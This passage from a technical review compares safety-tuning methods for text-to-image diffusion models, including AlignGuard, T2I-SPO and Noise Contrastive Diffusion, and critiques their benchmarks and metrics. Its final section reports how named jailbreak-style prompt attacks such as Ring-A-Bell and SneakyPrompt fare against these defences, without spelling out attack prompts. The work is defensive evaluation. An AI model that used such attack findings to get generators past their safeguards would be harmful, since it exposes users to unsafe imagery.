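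In the main comparison, the older methods were given only the seven category names, while AlignGuard was trained on thousands of examples in the same style as the CoProV2 test prompts, which gave it an advantage. On these prompts, 7 percent of AlignGuard's pictures were flagged, compared with 22 percent for ESD-u, 27 percent for Safe Latent Diffusion and 33 percent for UCE. AlignGuard also reduced unsafe images on test sets from other sources. It worked on two further models as well, lowering the flagged share from 51 to 12 percent for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 49 to 9 percent for SDXL, a larger model in the same family.

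It is unclear whether AlignGuard needs so much data. The share of pictures flagged was 10 percent after training on a tenth of the pairs, 16 percent with a quarter, 17 percent with half, and 7 percent with all of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method benefits from large datasets, but if more data steadily helped, half the pairs would not have given a worse result than a tenth. Chance differences between training runs may explain much of the pattern. The CLIP score is better evidence for using the full set, since it stayed near 27 with each of the three smaller sets and reached 32.32 with all the data.

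For a public release, Liu and colleagues advise merging the LoRA into the weights and publishing only the merged model, so that nobody can simply unload the LoRA. This protects new models, but anyone can still download the original, untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Models that generate in a few steps

Diffusion-DPO uses the error in the estimated noise as a stand-in for the likelihood of the image. Patel and colleagues show that this stand-in fails for few-step distilled models, which many services now use. These models learn from a larger diffusion model to produce an image in 2 to 8 steps rather than 50 to 100. Distillation can carry over unsafe content from the larger model and even amplify it. In tests by Patel and colleagues, a distilled model produced more nudity than the model it came from.

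For an ordinary diffusion model, an error in the noise and an error in the predicted clean picture $\hat x_0$ are the same thing up to a factor:

$$\|x_0-\hat x_0\|^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

In standard diffusion models, the error in the predicted noise and the error in the predicted clean picture rise and fall together. Some distilled models instead output a blend of the noisy input and the usual prediction, in proportions that depend on the step. The formula linking the two errors then no longer holds, and changing the noise error may have little effect on the picture. Patel and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO and its safety variants, trained on the same pairs, suppressed unsafe content much less effectively in such models. Using the error in the clean picture directly didn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't account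 for the property that lets these models skip steps.

That property is consistency. From two neighbouring noise levels of the same picture, the model should predict the same finished image. Patel and colleagues replace the noise error with the disagreement between two such predictions, again measured relative to the reference model:

$$\Delta^C_\theta=\|f_\theta(x_{t_j})-f_\theta(x_{t_{j-1}})\|^2-\|f_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_j})-f_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_{j-1}})\|^2$$

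Here $f$ is the predicted finished image. Training makes the predictions agree for safe pictures and disagree for unsafe ones, and a separate term protects other content. This is a rougher approximation than the original. It drops the terms in the exact likelihood that link distant steps, because a single pair of neighbouring steps can't supply them. Patel and colleagues call the result a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

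Training took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. The alternative, tuning the larger model and then distilling it again, takes at least 32 hours of computing on a faster card, according to published figures the team cites. The team found the safety results comparable. A preference loss with a good record on ordinary diffusion models may not work for developers who deploy few-step models.

### Fixed pairs or freshly sampled images

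All these methods prepare their images before training, while DDPO and GRPO generate new ones as the model changes. Lai and colleagues cite the heavy computation this requires as one reason for moving to DPO, along with the instability of reinforcement learning and the risk that training exploits flaws in the reward model. Kumar and colleagues report about 72 GPU-hours for a full run of their GRPO method. Each AlignGuard expert for Stable Diffusion took about 2 hours on one GPU, or 14 hours for all seven, not counting the one-time generation of the pairs. The two teams used different hardware, so the comparison is only approximate.

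Kumar and colleagues argue that the saving has a drawback, because fixed data can't track unsafe content that emerges as the model changes during training. This is plausible. AlignGuard's pictures come from the model being tuned, so at first they represent what it draws. After some training the model avoids those particular pictures, but it may draw other unsafe ones that no pair covers. Meanwhile the old pairs lose influence, whatever else the model has begun to draw. In the worked example, a pair's effect on the errors is proportional to $1-\sigma$ of the scaled gap. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.047, less than a tenth of its original value.

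Fresh sampling also has a weakness, because the model learns nothing from prompts that give only equally unsafe pictures. A fixed pair always includes a picture meant to be safe, so it can teach the model about prompts that never lead it to draw a safe picture. Fixed pairs may therefore work better at the start of training, and fresh samples later, once the model has changed.

The experimental evidence doesn't settle the question. In Kumar and colleagues' count of exposed body parts on I2P, AlignGuard (listed as Safe-DPO) has 425 detections, while their own main version has 31. But the AlignGuard model is Stable Diffusion 2.1 and theirs is Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table doesn't include the untuned 2.1 model, so readers can't separate the effect of AlignGuard's training from the effect of its starting point. Kumar and colleagues also trained on prompts about nudity, which this test measures,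 while AlignGuard's training prompts covered seven categories.

The two methods are almost level on the wider range of harms that Q16 detects, with inappropriate pictures making up 19.82 percent of AlignGuard's output and 18.07 percent of the output from Kumar and colleagues' method. AlignGuard's figure is puzzling because it is lower than the rates in all five categories reported for it, which range from 20.7 to 33.33 percent. The table has no rates for the other two categories.

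Kumar and colleagues also claim that training on pictures made in advance causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. AlignGuard's results offer little support for this, and they don't suggest that fixed pairs damage a model more than the group's own method does. AlignGuard raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID on photograph captions by about 1 point, whereas Kumar and colleagues' method raised FID by about 15 points, from 37.35 to 52.28, on a comparable set. The test conditions were not identical, and the group attributes its rise to training on generated pictures and considers FID a conservative measure.

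One of their runs comes closer to a fair test because it applied GRPO to prompts from AlignGuard's dataset. It reached a nudity rate of 0.5 percent and the best balance between safety and GenEval score among their variants. But its loss, preference source and base model all differ from AlignGuard's, so the result can't be attributed to fresh sampling.

A controlled comparison would use the same starting model, prompts, loss and judge in two runs. One run would train on pairs made by the original model, and the other would replace its pairs every few hundred updates with new ones from the current model. The derivation of Diffusion-DPO allows this, since the loss needs a preferred and a rejected picture but doesn't restrict when they were made. If the second run ended with fewer unsafe pictures on new prompts, that would be direct evidence for the claim, which for now is a reasonable hypothesis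 about a real weakness of fixed pairs.

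## Contrasting one safe image with many unsafe ones, and weighing severity

A preference pair contains one unsafe image, but the prompt behind it can produce many. Depending on the seed, a prompt about a quarrel might give a raised fist, a bleeding wound or a killing. If the training pair shows the wound, the model learns to avoid that image and similar ones, but the loss doesn't cover the other two. A pair also leaves out severity, because Diffusion-DPO uses which image is better but not by how much. The raised fist and the killing would each count simply as the rejected image.

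Noise Contrastive Diffusion (2026) compares a safe image with several unsafe ones. SC-DPO (2025) uses a model that grades how harmful an image is.

### The same prompt with different seeds

An average rate of unsafe images can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose 5 percent of a tuned model's images are unsafe. If 5 percent of prompts fail with every seed and the rest never fail, a user who tries ten seeds per prompt gets an unsafe image from 5 percent of prompts, the same as with one seed. If instead every prompt fails on 5 percent of seeds, ten independent tries produce at least one unsafe image for $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent, of prompts. Testing one image per prompt would give about 5 percent in both cases.

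Averages over large test sets vary little with the seed. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data affects unsafe output, trained five models on data containing 1.21 percent unsafe images and generated 10,000 images from each model with each of five generation seeds. Across the 25 runs, around 22 percent of images were unsafe, with a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points. Generation seeds accounted for half of that variance and training seeds for 6 percent. This stability is expected, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.4 points with 10,000 images. The averages don't show how often the output for a single prompt switches between safe and unsafe.

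### Noise Contrastive Alignment

The method for handling several outputs at once comes from work on language models. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) started from datasets with several responses to each prompt and a numerical rating for each response. Using such data with DPO requires reducing it to pairs, which discards the ratings and often most of the responses.

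Their method, NCA, aims at the same ideal model as DPO. A number $\alpha$ controls how sharply that model favours responses with a high reward $r$. The training task is a guessing game. A response comes either from the ideal model or from the reference model, and the tuned model has to estimate which. Let $s_i$ be the implied reward of response $i$, the scaled log-ratio $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ from the previous section. The estimated probability that the response came from the ideal model is $\sigma(s_i)$. For $K$ responses to one prompt, the loss is

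$$L_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[w_i\log\sigma(s_i)+\frac1K\log\sigma(-s_i)\right],\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to one and are largest for the best responses. The first term raises the implied reward of each response in proportion to its weight. The second term, the regulariser, lowers all of them with the same weight, $1/K$. Differentiating the loss gives the net push on a response:

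$$\text{push}_i=w_i\,\sigma(-s_i)-\frac1K\,\sigma(s_i)$$

Before training, every $s_i$ is zero, so the push is $\tfrac12(w_i-\tfrac1K)$. Responses with above-average weight become more likely, and the rest become less likely. The push reaches zero when $s_i=\log(Kw_i)$, so each response has its own target.

DPO has no such targets, so both responses can become less likely while its loss falls. Chen and colleagues found that the probability of preferred responses dropped during DPO training but rose during NCA training. They also derived a related method, InfoNCA, in which the model picks the ideal response from $K$ candidates. With two responses, InfoNCA becomes DPO as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

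Using more responses helped modestly. The team kept the best response for each prompt and varied the number of worse ones. The average score over two benchmarks and both methods rose from 81.9 with two responses in total to 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four. Splitting four responses into all six possible pairs and applying DPO to each did not help. The resulting model won only 48.1 percent of head-to-head comparisons with a model trained by ordinary DPO.

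The gains were larger on reasoning tasks, where good answers are rare and a model should stay close to them. The larger of two models averaged 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. Chen and colleagues suggest that DPO may be better suited to tasks such as summarising or role-playing, because the data for those tasks record only relative preferences.

### Why the loss doesn't transfer directly to unsafe images

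NCA looks well suited to image safety, since one prompt can supply a safe image and many unsafe ones. *Towards Seed-Robust Safety Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (ICML 2026) examines this extension and proposes a modified version, Noise Contrastive Diffusion (NCD). According to its abstract, existing defences vary significantly from seed to seed because one malicious prompt leads to complex clusters of harmful variants, and applying NCA directly has two flaws. Regularising the safe samples penalises safe content ("gradient reversal"), and the method suppresses all harmful images equally, regardless of severity.

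The abstract gives no formulas, but the original NCA loss shows how both could arise. Take the quarrel prompt, with one safe image and three unsafe ones, and let the reward be minus a severity grade. With $\alpha=1$ and $K=4$, the weights and the initial pushes are:

| Image | Reward | Weight | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people talking (safe) | 0 | 0.704 | +0.227 |
| Raised fist | −1 | 0.259 | +0.005 |
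| Bleeding wound | −3 | 0.035 | −0.107 |
| Killing | −6 | 0.002 | −0.124 |

The image of the killing has twice the severity grade of the image of the wound, but its downward push is only about 15 percent stronger. No image can start with a downward push greater than 0.125, because its weight can't fall below zero and the regulariser has a fixed weight of one quarter. The raised fist gets a slight upward push, since it has just over a quarter of the total weight. Reducing $\alpha$ would correct that, but then the safe image would take nearly all the weight and the three unsafe ones would each get a push of about −0.125. In this loss, severity matters mainly for unsafe images that are mild enough to keep some weight.

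Later in training, the loss can start to make the denoiser worse at the safe image. This happens once the image's implied reward exceeds its target of $\log(4\times0.704)$, about 1.04. In a diffusion model, the implied reward is $-\beta\Delta_\theta$, the scaled drop in denoising error. With $\beta = 500$, lowering the error on the safe image from 0.100 to 0.098 gives an implied reward of 1, just below the target. If the error falls to 0.097, the implied reward is 1.5 and the push becomes −0.076.

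This is probably what the team means by gradient reversal, though in a language model it is intended. At the target, the response is as likely as the ideal model would make it, given its rating. A developer who wants a calibrated mixture of good and less good outputs would want training to stop there, but one who wants the safe image to become as likely as possible would want it to continue.

### What Noise Contrastive Diffusion changes

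The team replaces the problematic regularisation with a pairwise kind, which defines a separate preference between the safe content and each harmful variant. For example, an image of a killing and one of a raised fist can each be compared separately with the safe image.

Pairwise terms could also bring back DPO's weakness of letting the model get worse at both images. A term that raises the safe image's own implied reward, like the first term in NCA, would counteract this, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the loss keeps one.

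The abstract reports that NCD lowers the attack success rate "at the seed level" to 6.2 percent, from 11.1 percent for the best existing methods. It also claims that NCD resists sophisticated adversarial prompts, produces good-quality images and works with several model architectures. The 44 percent drop is substantial, but the abstract doesn't define "seed level" or name the method that scored 11.1 percent. If the phrase means the share of individual images that are unsafe, the share of prompts that yield an unsafe image within ten tries could be anywhere from 6.2 to about 47 percent, depending on how the failures are spread across prompts. The number of prompts that stayed safe on every seed would make a stability claim easier to judge.

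### How severity can change the order

A small example with pairwise comparisons shows what severity weights can do. The weights are invented for illustration and are not NCD's. In a DPO comparison, the downward push on an unsafe image is $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the scaled gap by which the model already favours the safe image. Suppose earlier training has already moved the model away from the killing and, to a lesser extent, the wound, but has not affected the raised fist:

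| Unsafe image | Gap $g$ | Push without weights | Severity weight | Push with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised fist | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Bleeding wound | 1 | 0.269 | 2 | 0.538 |
| Killing | 1.5 | 0.182 | 4 | 0.730 |

Without weights, training pushes down the raised fist, the mildest image, most strongly because the model has learned least about it. The weights reverse the order, so the killing, the worst image, gets the strongest push and the model keeps improving on it.

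The raised fist gets the same push as before, so the weights in this example also increase the total amount of change. If a developer scaled them down to keep the total constant, the raised fist would get less correction than without weights, and the developer would be choosing which failures to tolerate for longer. Severity weighting also relies on accurate grades, because mistakenly giving a harmless image a severity of 4 would do four times as much damage as giving it a 1.

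### A model that grades harm

Weighing severity requires graded scores, but existing detectors mostly return a yes or no. In *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score how harmful an image is. A small trainable adapter converts the output of a frozen CLIP image encoder into one number, the safety cost, which is higher for more harmful images.

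The team collected 15,000 harmful prompts from I2P and DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users, and generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Combining these images with each other and with clean ones gave 80,000 pairs. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that processes images as well as text, judged which image in each pair was more harmful. Each image also has a label $S$, which is $+1$ if it is harmful and $-1$ if it is harmless. With $x_h$ for the more harmful image and $x_m$ for the milder one, the cost model $C$ minimises

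$$L_{\text{cost}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x_h)-C(x_m)\big)+\eta\big(\log\sigma(S_hC(x_h))+\log\sigma(S_mC(x_m))\big)\Big]$$

The first term ranks the two images and has the same form as a preference loss. It depends only on the difference between their costs, so adding 10 to every cost would not change it. The terms with $\eta$ fix the zero point by pushing the costs of harmful images above zero and those of harmless images below it. Ruan and colleagues set $\eta$ to 100, so these terms dominate until the model classifies images confidently. Some signs in the paper's formulas, including in the first term, contradict its stated aims, so the version here uses signs that match those aims.

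A third part, called cost anchoring, limits how much the cost can vary among safe images. The reason becomes clear from how the method uses the number. Each image gets a combined reward:

$$R_\lambda(x,c)=R(x,c)-\lambda\,C(x)$$

$R$ is PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer for a given prompt, and $\lambda$ is 0.15 in the later experiments. As in *ShieldDiff*, quality can outweigh harm if the penalty is too small. An unsafe image with a PickScore of 20.5 and a cost of 4 would score higher than a safe one with a PickScore of 20.0 and a cost of −6 if $\lambda$ were below 0.05.

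If two harmless landscapes had costs of −4 and −12, the difference in cost would give the second an advantage of 1.2 points, which could easily outweigh a real difference in quality. Anchoring keeps such costs close together, so that the ranking of safe images depends on PickScore.

### Severity as a label instead of a weight

SC-DPO labels the image with the higher combined reward as preferred, then trains with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss. The cost grades severity and can change which image is preferred, but it does not affect the pair's weight in training. If the denoising errors are the same, pairing a safe image with one of a killing gives the same loss as pairing it with one of a raised fist. In the quarrel example, the pushes would therefore be the unweighted ones.

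Ruan and colleagues use the combined reward to define a Bradley–Terry probability that one image is preferred to the other. This probability would be close to one when the other image is very harmful and nearer one half when it is borderline. Training on it as a soft label would preserve some of the information about severity, much as NCA does.

The first version of the paper introduced a dataset, SCP-10K. For harmful prompts, it pairs harmful images with safe versions, which the team made by repainting the harmful part and keeping the rest of the picture consistent, for the same reason that DUO edits its images. The dataset also contains preference pairs for clean prompts, which are meant to protect general quality. Training emphasizes difficult pairs, whose loss falls unusually slowly, by adding altered copies of their images. The evidence for this step is that training loss falls faster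 and reaches a lower value, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model generates fewer unsafe images.

A later revision renames the method T2I-SPO and trains on part of a larger dataset, LibraAlign-100K. The table shows its main results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns give the percentage of inappropriate images, and the last gives the average safety cost on all of I2P. The team used the sexual prompts from NSFW-56K, another prompt collection.

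| Method | I2P, sexual | NSFW-56K, sexual | I2P, all | Mean cost, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.90 | 57.05 | 35.49 | −4.21 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | 11.92 | 36.35 | 18.83 | −7.09 |
| ESD-u | 5.05 | 14.05 | 21.31 | −6.58 |
| RECE | 4.70 | 13.70 | 23.52 | −6.11 |
| AlignGuard | 10.53 | 19.80 | 13.18 | −6.14 |
| T2I-SPO | 4.40 | 13.65 | 17.07 | −7.73 |

T2I-SPO has the lowest rate on sexual prompts, but its lead over RECE would be only about three images if each of I2P's 931 sexual prompts gave one image. Across all seven categories, AlignGuard produces fewer inappropriate images. Ruan and colleagues cite their method's better average cost as evidence that it also makes the remaining unsafe images less severe.

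The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The average covers every image, so it can fall because harmless images score lower, even if the worst ones are unchanged. Averaging over only the flagged images would settle the question. The model that grades the images also helped choose the preferred images during training, which favours T2I-SPO over methods that never used it.

UAScore, the team's combined measure of safety and quality, passes cost and PickScore through separate S-shaped curves and averages the results. Another problem is that the safety curve flattens out early. On I2P's sexual prompts, ESD-u and T2I-SPO have mean costs of −6.38 and −8.14, but they receive about 0.489 and 0.498 of the 0.5 points available for safety. Most of the difference between their total scores, 0.665 and 0.757, therefore comes from image quality.

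As in the counts by Kumar and colleagues, the ranking on NSFW-56K depends on which body parts are included. NudeNet detected 303 exposed parts in T2I-SPO's images, the lowest total, and 470 in AlignGuard's. But 68 of T2I-SPO's detections were breasts, buttocks or genitalia, compared with 37 of AlignGuard's. On I2P's sexual prompts, T2I-SPO had fewer detections than AlignGuard both in total and for these more explicit parts, where it had 4 compared with 30.

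The quality results favour combining safety with general preferences. On harmless prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between images, the ImageReward score rose from 0.161 to 0.282 after T2I-SPO and fell to −0.106 after AlignGuard. The CLIP score fell from 27.5 to 27.0 after T2I-SPO and to 25.9 after AlignGuard. T2I-SPO trains partly on choices made by PickScore, so higher scores from another preference model are not surprising, but they do suggest that training on safety pairs need not override general preferences. As expected, when $\lambda$ was too large, safety decided every preference and the CLIP score declined.

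On adversarial prompts from two published attacks, T2I-SPO produced inappropriate images 5.5 and 30.2 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 and 33.8 percent for ESD-u. All the tests used a fixed seed, which makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a prompt that produced a safe image might produce an inappropriate one with another seed.

### Hateful images and kernelised DPO

Severity and variation across seeds are harder to handle for hate, which automated judges detect poorly. In *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DETONATE from about 25,000 hateful posts concerning race, gender or disability. They used each post as a prompt to generate ten images, which vision-language models and human annotators labelled. They then paired one non-hateful image with one hateful image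 from each set. The labels cover only hate that a viewer can recognise without reading the prompt.

Ten images per prompt would suit a method like NCD, but the pairing discards eight of them. The dataset's size is also puzzling, because one pair for each of the 25,000 prompts would give 25,000 pairs, but the paper claims about 100,000.

The accompanying method passes the preference through a kernel, a function that measures similarity, and adds a term for how well each image's vector matches the prompt's. This is meant to help the model apply what it learns from one pair to similar cases. One kernel is $\exp(-u^2/2h^2)$, where $u$ is the log-ratio between the probabilities of the safe and hateful images and $h$ is a width. It is largest when $u$ is zero and has the same value for $u=2$ and $u=-2$. As written, maximising it would make the two images equally likely, so the preference for the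 safe one would have to come from elsewhere in the objective.

Prasad and colleagues also propose the Alignment Quality Index, which scores how tightly a model's internal activations cluster for safe images and for unsafe ones, and how far apart the two clusters are. The index could reveal a weakness that testing finished images would miss. However, a model can separate safe and hateful images well internally and still generate both, so a high index is not evidence that the model generates fewer hateful images.

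## Whether the tuning holds on new unsafe prompts

Safety tuning has to work on prompts the model has never seen, because no training set can include every unsafe prompt people will write. Some new prompts describe a harm covered in training, but in different words, such as another description of a riot when the training captions described street riots. Others ask for a harm that training left out, such as violence when all the unsafe training prompts concerned nudity. Adversarial prompts come from a search for text that defeats the safeguard.

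A good result on one kind of prompt is weak evidence about other kinds, and some tests include less new material than they seem to. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested T2I-SPO on I2P after drawing some of its harmful training prompts from the same set. Its rate of 17.07 percent on I2P is therefore little evidence of how it handles new prompts. The table sorts the main tests by what was new in them.

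| Method | Unsafe training prompts | Trained harm, new wording | Untrained harm | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffusion-R1 (Kumar and colleagues) | About 1,900, all on nudity | New nudity prompts; I2P's sexual prompts | I2P's other six categories | None |
| AlignGuard (Liu and colleagues) | 723 concepts in seven categories | I2P and UD | Experts trained on one category | Four attacks |
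| T2I-SPO (Ruan and colleagues) | Partly from I2P, seven categories | NSFW-56K | None | Two attacks |
| *FlowErase-RL* | Nudity | I2P, counting exposed body parts | None | Six prompt sets |
| Steering agent (Han and Lee) | 1,400 from I2P | 647 other I2P prompts | None | Four attacks |

### New wording for a trained harm

AlignGuard provides the most evidence on new unsafe prompts. A language model wrote all its training captions, but Liu and colleagues tested it on prompts written by people, taken from I2P and UD (Unsafe Diffusion), a set of 932 prompts in five categories. They also tested it on 8,000 prompts built from 200 harmful concepts that were not among the 723 used in training. The table gives the percentage of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged, before and after tuning.

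| Test prompts | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2 test set, trained concepts | 51 → 7 | 51 → 12 | 49 → 9 |
| 200 untrained concepts | 41 → 6 | – | 45 → 6 |
| I2P | 36 → 11 | 35 → 12 | 31 → 8 |
| UD | 52 → 16 | 55 → 17 | 47 → 11 |

The paper's text gives 8 percent for I2P on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its table gives 11 percent, and 8 percent is the figure for SDXL. With either figure, AlignGuard did better on both I2P and UD than the three older methods tested with it. The best of those were Safe Latent Diffusion on I2P, with 19 percent, and ESD-u on UD, with 21 percent.

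For Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuning removed about 86 percent of the flagged images on trained concepts and 85 percent on untrained ones, but only 69 percent on I2P and on UD, whose prompts had different authors. The tuned model may be responding partly to the style of machine-written captions, which real users' prompts wouldn't share.

False alarms don't explain the gap. The same detectors flag about 6 percent of images made from harmless photograph captions. If about 6 percent of the images in every test set are false alarms, the true rates after tuning are close to zero for the machine-written prompts, about 5 percent for I2P and about 10 percent for UD.

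Ruan and colleagues repeated the I2P test on AlignGuard and found that the rate fell from 35.49 to 13.18 percent, close to the originally reported fall from 36 to 11 percent. They were promoting a competing method, so they had no motive to make AlignGuard look good.

Kumar and colleagues used Grok, a language model from xAI, to write their nudity prompts for training and more than 2,200 others for testing. They also varied the sampler, the procedure that takes the denoising steps, because users of a downloaded model can choose their own. By the end of training, NudeNet's average unsafe score was close to zero with all nine samplers, whereas it stayed above 0.6 without the safety reward. Grok wrote both sets of prompts, though, and I2P's sexual prompts are a harder test. On those, the share of images that Q16 flagged fell from 60.2 to 11.60 percent.

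### A harm that training left out

Kumar and colleagues used only nudity prompts as unsafe examples, so I2P's other six categories test whether the tuning extends to types of harm absent from those examples. The table gives the percentage of images that Q16 flagged in each category. The last column contains Kumar and colleagues' figures for AlignGuard, which they list as Safe-DPO.

| Category | SD 1.4 | Main version | Without safe phrases | AlignGuard |
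|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 60.2 | 11.60 | 27.18 | 20.7 |
| Shocking images | 59.5 | 14.60 | 26.17 | – |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.86 | 36.83 | 33.33 |
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.02 | 30.74 | – |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.33 | 32.01 | 32.43 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.12 | 39.56 | 22.59 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.00 | 40.44 | 30.30 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.07 | 33.43 | 19.82 |

The main version improves in every category. The share of images flagged falls by 81 percent for sexual content, by 75 percent for shocking images and by roughly two thirds for self-harm, hate and violence. For harassment and illegal activity it falls by only about a third, which leaves a quarter of the images flagged. Some other methods do better on those two categories. With Receler, an erasure method from 2024, 21.7 percent of images are flagged for harassment, and with CASteer, which steers a model as it generates,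 17.61 percent are flagged for illegal activity.

Harassment and illegal activity may be harder because they often depend on what people are doing to each other, which is less visible than bare skin or blood. The reward also covers them less. One of its safe phrases is "no nudity, no gore, no weapons", which includes much of what makes a picture violent or shocking but little that is specific to bullying or fraud.

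The version without the safe phrases only penalises unsafe content. It is a cleaner test of untrained harms because its remaining phrases mention only sexual content. It still lowers the rate for violence from 46.3 to 32.01 percent, about half the drop in the main version. The rates for harassment and illegal activity are 2.1 and 0.4 points higher than in the untouched model. With a few hundred prompts per category, these differences could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that this version doesn't help with either.

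The overall rate of 19.82 percent in the AlignGuard column should be treated with caution because it is lower than every category rate listed. The five known rates average 27.9 percent, but dividing their sum by seven, as though the missing rates were zero, gives 19.9 percent, which may be how the figure arose. The base model also differs, so the closeness of 18.07 and 19.82 percent is not a sound basis for comparing the two methods.

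Liu and colleagues also tested each of AlignGuard's seven single-category experts on all seven categories of their test set, including the six it was not trained on. Averaged over the experts, 16 percent of images were flagged in an expert's own category and 19 percent in the other six, compared with 51 percent for the untuned model. The expert trained only on sexual content lowered the flagged share from 54 to 25 percent for violence and from 44 to 19 percent for illegal activity.

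Training on the right category therefore added only about 3 points of benefit. Almost everything the experts learned applied across categories, even ones that look quite different from those they trained on.

### A concept of safety or a shift in style and subject

A model could lower its inappropriate rate on I2P by learning something general about harmful scenes, by drifting towards mild, cheerful subjects whenever a prompt is dark, or by drifting towards a tidy photographic style that detectors rarely flag. Kumar and colleagues report that all seven categories improved steadily over training, with sexual content improving fastest, but that pattern is consistent with any of these explanations.

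Both methods favor pleasant or wholesome content as well as the absence of harm. AlignGuard's preferred images come from captions that a language model rewrote to be very positive, so each expert could learn the same general preference for pleasant scenes. Kumar and colleagues reward similarity to phrases such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo". In some experiments they used a longer list that included "a peaceful outdoor landscape" and "a cute animal photo", which have little to do with safety.

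AlignGuard's small change in FID on harmless captions is evidence against a drift that affects every prompt equally, but it would not reveal a drift confined to prompts that sound dark or offensive.

Overlap between categories could also explain the results of Kumar and colleagues. A picture made from a violent or shocking prompt can also contain nudity. Q16 classifies the picture as a whole, so if tuning removes the nudity, the picture may pass even though the violence is unchanged. Counting only images that show violence, before and after tuning, would remove this ambiguity.

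Tuning can be compared with steering using results from *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which applied Safe Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and specified one kind of harm to avoid at a time. The table gives the percentage of harmful images.

| Harm named in the guidance | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
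| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

Naming the harm that matches the prompt works far better than naming a different one, which is evidence against Stable Diffusion having a single internal direction from safe to unsafe. Naming sexual content also halves the rate of unsafe images on violent prompts, but naming violence barely lowers the rate on sexual prompts, and naming hate raises it slightly. Naming all the harms at once works badly for sexual content because the separate directions partly cancel.

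So pushing a model away from nudity can reduce violent images even if nothing in the process concerns violence. The version that Kumar and colleagues trained without safe phrases follows this pattern, with a moderate improvement on violence and none on illegal activity. AlignGuard does not, since its violence expert cut the rate on sexual prompts from 54 to 18 percent, while naming violence in the guidance had almost no effect on such prompts. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different prompts and guidance changes no weights. But it suggests that the breadth of AlignGuard's experts comes from something their training pairs share, and the cheerful rewriting is an obvious candidate.

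A better test would use pairs of prompts with the same visible elements, only one of them harmful. For example, a cook holding a knife could be paired with a man threatening someone with one, and a surgeon with blood on her gloves with an attacker with blood on his. The harm should come from a category absent from training. A model that has learned a concept of harm would still draw the cook and the surgeon as asked. A model that has only moved away from knives and blood would fail on both prompts in each pair, and one that now makes images more cheerful in general might put the cook in a sunny garden. People should judge the images, because a detector could make the same mistake as the model. They would need several images per prompt, since existing defences vary with the seed, according to *Towards Seed-Robust Safety Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*.

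A control run that neither paper includes would also help. A developer could tune the same model with the same algorithm on harmless prompts only, rewarding bright, conventional photographs without any reference to nudity or violence. If this lowered the inappropriate rate on I2P almost as much as safety tuning did, style would account for most of the improvement.

### Prompts built to defeat the safeguard

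Liu and colleagues used four published attack methods to produce adversarial versions of their CoProV2 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images that were flagged.

| Attack | Untuned | ESD-u | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| P4D | 48 | 23 | 7 |
| SneakyPrompt | 57 | 21 | 9 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 67 | 43 | 12 |

AlignGuard's rates under attack are close to its 7 percent on ordinary prompts from the same set. But MMA-Diffusion and P4D were weak attacks in this test, because the untuned model produced unsafe images less often on their versions of the prompts than on the ordinary ones, where its rate was 51 percent. Only SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell made the prompts more dangerous, so most of the evidence comes from those two attacks. On Ring-A-Bell, AlignGuard's rate was 12 percent, much lower than ESD-u's 43 percent.

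T2I-SPO, also trained with a preference loss, had less consistent results, and testing it on SneakyPrompt alone would have made it look nearly secure. It scored 5.5 percent there, less than half of UCE's 12.0 percent, but 30.2 percent on MMA-Diffusion, not far below UCE's 36.8 percent.

Results for an attack can't be compared directly across papers, because the starting prompts, judges and settings all affect them. ESD-u scored 22 percent on MMA-Diffusion and 21 percent on SneakyPrompt in the AlignGuard paper, but 33.8 and 9.0 percent in tests by Ruan and colleagues. Success rates on untuned models also vary. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 98.1 percent for Ring-A-Bell and 80.4 percent for MMA-Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4, far above the 67 and 43 percent that Liu and colleagues measured on version 1.5. Lowering the rate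 to 12 percent is stronger evidence that a defence works if the attack almost always succeeded without it.

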